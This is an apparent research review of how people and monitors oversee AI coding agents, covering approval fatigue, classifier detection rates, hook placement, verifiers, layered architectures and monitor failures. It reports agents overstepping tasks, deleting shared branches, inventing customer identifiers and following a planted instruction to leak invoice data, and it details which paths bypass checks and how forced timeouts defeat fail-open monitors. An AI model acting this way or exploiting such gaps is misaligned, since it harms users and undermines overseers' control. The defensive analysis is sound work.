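Anthropic tested the veto directly in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the verdicts of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

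| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Adding the testers as a second check, and blocking every command that either refused, would have raised detection to only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

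Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. A product that showed fewer prompts could avoid most of the decline and still leave detection very low, since testers missed about five commands in six even early in a session.

These figures may not carry over to developers at work. The testers may have been less careful than someone working on a live database because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one planted command, and a clearly dangerous command is probably easier for a classifier to recognise than an agent's well-meant overreach. Anthropic makes the product that did better in the comparison and gives no false positive rate for either side.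 These limits don't easily explain the size of the gap, but the 13.6% figure is not fixed across reviewers and settings.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. But 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, the prompts used plain language, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Most participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only about a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

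### What the prompt shows

A reviewer can't refuse a command for reasons that don't appear in the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer can see the problem only if they know both the original restriction and what went into the file.

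They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
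| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. The last version added a sentence that connected the steps, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Reviewers did better with this version than with the log, but with 20 people per version the difference could be due to chance. The added sentence didn't help with violations that ran through several intermediate files, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

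Better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the organised evidence. Few developers would accept that for routine commands. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

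### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

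This comparison covers real projects, which the experiment did not, but the percentages depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 100 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,587 manual sessions and 4,167 auto mode sessions in total, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need the rate of harm among all sessions or a random sample of them.

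Users also choose their mode, and developers who work on production systems may prefer to approve each command. Their mistakes would do more damage in any mode. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't establish how much safer.

### Do people look harder at plans?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were bad. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they review commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission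 checks switched off.

The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used a model to classify the decisions made in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan covers things users have opinions about, whereas a permission prompt is often about the syntax of a command.

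Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different library, want a smaller change or forgot to mention a requirement. If rejections were unrelated to danger, a 39% rejection rate would still stop 39% of dangerous plans by chance, along with 39% of safe ones. It could stop fewer dangerous plans if the harmful steps were in plans that otherwise looked good. Researchers therefore can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether people recognise dangerous plans. They also need to know which plans were dangerous.

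### The plan-then-execute study

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) recruited 347 people online to work with an assistant built on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment, and analysed 248 of them after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The assistant's initial plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

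He et al. varied users' control over planning and execution separately, which produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it. During execution, some could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action, while others watched the assistant run by itself.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Averaged over the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, people distrusted flawed plans and correct plans each about 13% of the time, so their distrust didn't indicate whether a plan was good. The flaws were ordinary errors, not dangerous steps, but the result shows how easily a flawed, well-organised plan can pass inspection.

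The effect of involving people depended on the task. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | Mixed | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

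A reviewer at the action stage can refuse or correct what the agent proposes but often can't supply what it left out. The currency plan, for example, put two exchanges into one step. The assistant turned each step into a single action, so it always missed one exchange. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step, but those involved only in execution couldn't, because they had no way to add a step.

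Editing also lowered plan quality on all three tasks that started with a correct plan, and the alarm task then failed more often. Involving participants in execution helped most with the trip task, where the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants could see the mismatch once they had a concrete itinerary to compare with the request.

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The evidence is modest, since the trip was the only task where involvement in execution made a statistically significant improvement, and the overall averages didn't differ significantly. Involvement at either stage also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and people have fewer errors to fix in a current model's plans but the same opportunity to damage a good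 plan.

### When experienced users interrupt

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users shift towards this kind of supervision as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from the user's message until Claude stops working.

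Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to monitoring and intervening when necessary. The Decoder is less favourable, concluding from the same data that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns alone. The increase in interventions may also reflect harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users monitor the agent.

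Judging by the recorded reasons, users interrupt mostly to steer the agent. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include preventing a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

Interrupting an agent is a good way to correct gradual drift, but it would not have saved the fourteen branches. People also seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to follow. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex.

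### Fewer decisions, or a person at every irreversible action?

One response to these results is to ask people for fewer but more consequential decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every prompt draws on, although its supporting results come from a model, not human subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports it.

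In Yan's study, showing users fewer prompts did not improve their decisions. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and passed only ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than those who reviewed all 18 actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, so the remaining reviewers may have been more permissive. With only 18 actions, fatigue had little time to build up, so the results apply better to short sessions than to a day of coding.

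The other approach is to require a person's approval before every irreversible action, however many requests this creates. A refusal at that point still prevents the loss, and the reviewer can see the actual command, including details the plan may have omitted.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls would ask for approval once or twice, which leaves the reviewer time for the fuller prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. The estimate relies on a model's classification of individual calls, and the share will be higher for an agent whose job is to send email. The harness also has to identify irreversible calls correctly, because the reviewer never sees a call that it labels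 reversible.

Plan approval is still worth keeping because it lets users correct the goal before the agent has done any work. Users know what they want better than any monitor can infer it. They are less reliable at finding technical errors in a plan, so their approval shouldn't exempt later actions from checks. Automated plan checks avoid reviewer fatigue, but they can't supply a preference that the user never stated.

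A review prompt should ask users about what they meant to authorize, since most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent. If the prompt is only "Allow this git command?", the user has to assess syntax. A better prompt would state that the command deletes fourteen branches from the shared server, quote the request to "clean up old branches", list the branch names, and offer to delete only local branches instead. The user then has to make a choice, which older automation research suggests will keep them more alert than confirming one already made. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing tools that let the user approve, reject, edit, or comment on an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach.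 Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete the branches with one command could reasonably try another.

None of these experiments tested such a prompt on developers who were working on their own projects and rarely saw a dangerous request. A company could test this by occasionally showing its staff fake dangerous requests that never run and counting how many they refuse.

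## How should several hooks be placed and combined?

A person can refuse only the actions that reach the approval prompt, and a monitor can judge only the actions that pass through its hook. A developer who adds more hooks therefore has to choose each hook's stage in the loop, which determines what data exists when the check runs, and separately its position in the software, which determines which actions the check receives.

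In the branch run, for example, a check at the action stage could sit in several places. A hook in the harness could read the delete command before the shell ran it. If the shell tool ran on a remote server, a gateway (a program that relays traffic between an agent and its tool servers) could read the command before it reached the server. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could stop git as it started. Each could prevent the deletion, but each would receive different data and cover a different set of actions. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) similarly separates where a defence sits from which safety decision it makes and when.

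### Which actions reach the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) works out how much each hook position covers. It lists 15 kinds of path from an agent's decision to its effect, such as a request to a remote tool server or a program that the harness starts, and compares eight designs, including one with no control. The table shows the main designs and leaves out paths whose outcome depends on how a particular system is set up.

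| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other network traffic blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked | The full request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
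| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The hook position with the broadest coverage provides the least information about what an action means. A kernel monitor can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool call or session the process belonged to, and it also records unrelated programs on the same machine. In the branch run, the monitor would have no user request to compare with the deletion.

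Adding a gateway to the permission system gives the monitor more to read but doesn't cover any new paths. Five of the 15 paths bypass every check in the designs above the kernel, so combining those designs can't cover them. A network filter can still help because it blocks one path that the permission system misses. Toyoda and colleagues don't count this as checking because the filter never evaluates the action, but it still prevents the harm. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that some controls belong in network isolation and system design instead of live checks.

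The harness and the kernel complement each other better. According to the same analysis, together they would check 14 of the 15 paths, and whether they checked the last would depend on the setup. The request checker in the LAAS robots did not need such a pairing, because all of the planner's requests crossed one narrow interface.

Most of these figures come from analysis, not measurement. Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed script of 15 actions, without a language model, that used only four of the paths, and compared each control's log with an independent recording from the kernel. The gateway and harness designs behaved as predicted. The kernel product they tested, ActPlane, checked only seven of the 15 actions, and the eight it missed included all seven tool calls. A kernel monitor receives only the events its developers wrote hooks for, so 13 paths is an upper limit. An action counts as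 checked if it reached the control, but the control may still make the wrong decision.

### What a second check adds

When two checks cover the same action, their combined miss rate depends on whether they miss the same actions. Suppose a plan check misses 30% of dangerous actions (an assumed figure) and an action check misses 17%, as auto mode's classifier did on overeager actions. If their errors are independent, both checks miss 0.30 × 0.17 = 5.1% of dangerous actions. If the plan check misses every action that the action check misses, the combined miss rate is 17%, the same as with the action check alone.

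Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives one measurement of how often human testers and a classifier miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, so some commands were probably hard for both.

Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the checks different information. Two models that both read "clean up old branches" may make the same mistake about what the user authorised, even if one reads the plan and the other reads the command. A few lines of code that compare the command with a list of protected branches would not make that mistake.

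A second check also adds false alarms. The table combines the classifier's 0.4% false positive rate with an assumed 1% for the plan check, and treats all errors as independent.

| Rule for blocking | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Chance of a wrong block in 200 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier objects (no plan check) | 17% | 0.4% | 55% |
| Either check objects | 5.1% | 1.4% | 94% |
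| Both checks object | 42% | 0.004% | 0.8% |

Auto mode blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it, so adding the slower stage cut false positives but raised misses. Blocking when either check flags an action suits rare, irreversible actions, where a wrong block does little harm compared with a miss. Applying that rule to routine actions would interrupt nearly every long session.

### The verifier tax

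These calculations treat each action separately, but a user also needs the agent to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how checks affect whole tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service. Agents in τ-bench must follow written policies, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

The study tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks in three setups: the agent alone, the agent with a planning step and a general verifier, and the agent with a verifier that also had the policy rules in its prompt. The same model filled every role. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could retry up to three times per turn. Each task was repeated three times per model and setup, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table compares the agent alone with the version whose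 verifier had the rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, alone | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, alone | Completed safely, with verifier | Tokens used, relative to alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

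The verifier at least doubled token use, had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed, and made few of those completions safe. Sah and colleagues call the extra computation the "verifier tax".

The loss of completed tasks from adding a verifier did not grow steadily with longer runs. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without the verifier and 9.3% with it. After fifteen turns, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%, so the checks had mostly delayed the agent. GLM-4-9B's completion rate was 3.4 percentage points lower with the verifier after 30 turns, which is within the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 30 turns to 80 did not help.

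In the study, the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks, yet about 97% of the retail tasks completed with the verifier still contained a violation. Blocking didn't cause this, since the agent completed no retail tasks safely without a verifier either. The 94% figure almost certainly leaves out many of the violations that the later audit counted. If each attempted violation had an independent 6% chance of getting through, a run would need more than 50 attempts to have a 97% chance of containing a violation, but these runs lasted at most 15 turns.

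Most of the retail violations were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent looked up a made-up name and postcode, and the simulated system accepted them. Sah and colleagues suggest that code should reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. They didn't test this, and a working version would also have to accept identifiers supplied by the customer.

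The study gives weak evidence about capable agents. Runs with no verifier rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with rejections but no tool errors, so the models' general weakness explains most of the failures. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it, although two other benchmarks show a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks. By contrast, feedback from a guard raised task completion in Mou and colleagues' results with GPT-4o.

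### Three layers with probabilistic contracts

A verifier can't recognise an invented customer number without the real records. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this point about missing information into a general argument for layers. In its example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms and bring water where needed.

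| Layer | What it checks | When the facts become available | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request and the rules | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | Whether the robot is certified to act in these surroundings | After it reads its sensors | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
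| Functional | Whether movement stays within physical limits | While it moves | Holds the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

A check can detect the clinical procedure only after the robot reads its sensors, and it can detect people entering the corridor during the move only once the robot is moving. A system therefore needs at least three stages to answer all three questions. A single component could answer them in sequence, but Bensalem and colleagues would count that as three layers with hidden boundaries, which are harder to audit.

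Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is in turn the functional layer's assumption. The probability that the whole system is safe is then

*P*(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>,

where *p*<sub>U</sub> is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, *p*<sub>O|U</sub> is the same for the operational layer when the user layer's guarantee holds, and *p*<sub>F|OU</sub> is the same for the functional layer when both of the others hold. With the paper's illustrative values, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

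The formula holds whether or not the layers fail independently. If engineers know only the probability that each layer's guarantee holds, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77 and at most 0.90. All three guarantees must hold, so fewer plans fail overall if the same plans break several of them. This kind of overlap is harmful, however, when two checks guard against the same danger.

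Another of the paper's formulas has an error that matters for safety. The paper starts with the 0.77, adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and presents the result as a lower bound. But the result exceeds the true probability by the chance that all three layers fail at once. In the paper's own example, the "lower bound" is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826.

The contracts also require measuring these probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Agent runs aren't independent, since each step depends on earlier ones, and replacing the model means measuring again. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the formulas as targets for certification rather than usable certificates. Measurement is even harder when an attacker chooses the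 inputs, because past failure rates may then be a poor guide to future ones.

The argument is weakest at its start, where the proof treats the plan as complete before the agent observes anything. In the branch run, there was no complete plan to check until the agent had read the listing. The architecture allows a revised plan when a later layer detects a problem, but an agent that plans as it goes would have to return to the user layer on every pass. The functional layer also has no obvious counterpart in an agent that sends email. The argument still supports the more modest claim that each check has to run when the facts it needs are available, but this doesn't fix the number of layers at three.

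### Swiss cheese

Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, propose overlapping layers. The name comes from a model of accidents in which every barrier has holes, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. From a review of 32 studies, they derive an architecture in which designers define each layer by the quality it protects (such as privacy or security), the stage of processing, and the component it guards (such as a plan, a tool or the agent's memory). One layer might protect privacy in prompts and another security in tools.

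Layers in the Swiss cheese design can catch what others miss, unlike those in Bensalem and colleagues' architecture, where even a perfect check on the request does not prevent a collision. The Swiss cheese design relies on its layers making different mistakes. If four layers each miss 30% of dangerous actions independently, only 0.8% get past all four. If they all use the same language model and start from the same false premise, the figure could be as high as 30%. Claude Mythos 5's false premise that it was attacking a simulated person could pass through several layers in this way.

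Shamsujjoha and colleagues state that the holes in the layers fall in different places, but they don't test this and leave operational validation outside the paper's scope. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly criticises layered defences in industry for relying mainly on testing and lacking formal proofs of coverage. The architecture is useful as a checklist of places to consider for hooks. To find out whether the layers work together, a developer would have to run the same dangerous cases through all of them and count how many get past every layer.

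### When a monitor fails

A monitor can crash, time out or never start. ActPlane loaded on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others that Toyoda and colleagues tried. A monitor that isn't running raises no alarms, so its log can look the same as that of a monitor with nothing to report. Their test framework guards against this before each run by issuing one action that the policy must refuse. The run starts only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. A harness could do the same test at the start of a session and repeat it during long runs.

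When a check returns no result, the harness can let the action proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Suppose a monitor times out on 1% of calls, at random. Failing open would raise the share of dangerous actions missed from 17% to 17.8% for a weak monitor, but from 0.1% to 1.1% for a very good one. That elevenfold increase removes most of the very good monitor's benefit. If an attacker can cause timeouts, failing open also lets them bypass the check for the actions they choose.

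Failing closed, however, blocks harmless calls when a hook times out. At the same 1% timeout rate, 87% of sessions with 200 harmless calls would have at least one wrong block. A single retry lowers this to about 2% if the timeouts are independent. Retries don't help during an outage, when every call fails until somebody restores the service.

Sah and colleagues provide limited evidence about what is lost by stopping a run after repeated rejections. After three rejections in one turn, their harness accepted the agent's last proposal so that the run could continue. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and only one of the 28 completed its task, so ending those runs would have lost one completed task. This suggests that an agent may gain little from overriding repeated refusals. The verifier was working in these cases, so they don't show what happens when a monitor is down.

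Whether an agent should proceed when a monitor fails depends on the action. Reading a file can go ahead if the harness checks the agent's later attempts to send anything out. Deleting remote branches should wait, because the delay usually does little harm and the loss may be permanent. Clean-up steps need a backup check that doesn't depend on the failed monitor, because blocking them can leave a payment or a transfer half-finished.

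A harness can also limit what the agent may do without stopping it. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the operational layer sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how far it may go before the next checkpoint, and tightens these limits when conditions get worse. A coding harness could do the same when a classifier fails. It could still allow file reading and project edits, remove the shell and network tools, and hold other requests until the classifier works again or a person reviews them. Shamsujjoha and colleagues list deferral, human intervention and redundant components among the actions a guardrail can take.

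Failing closed can also trap an agent in a loop, where it repeats a request and the harness keeps refusing. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. They warn that developers sometimes set a limit but place it outside the path that repeats. In one project, a break statement ended only an inner loop, while the outer loop continued for as long as the model requested more tool calls. A retry limit inside the monitor has the same flaw if the agent can start a new request each time. The harness has to count refusals and timeouts across the whole run and stop the agent when the count reaches the limit.
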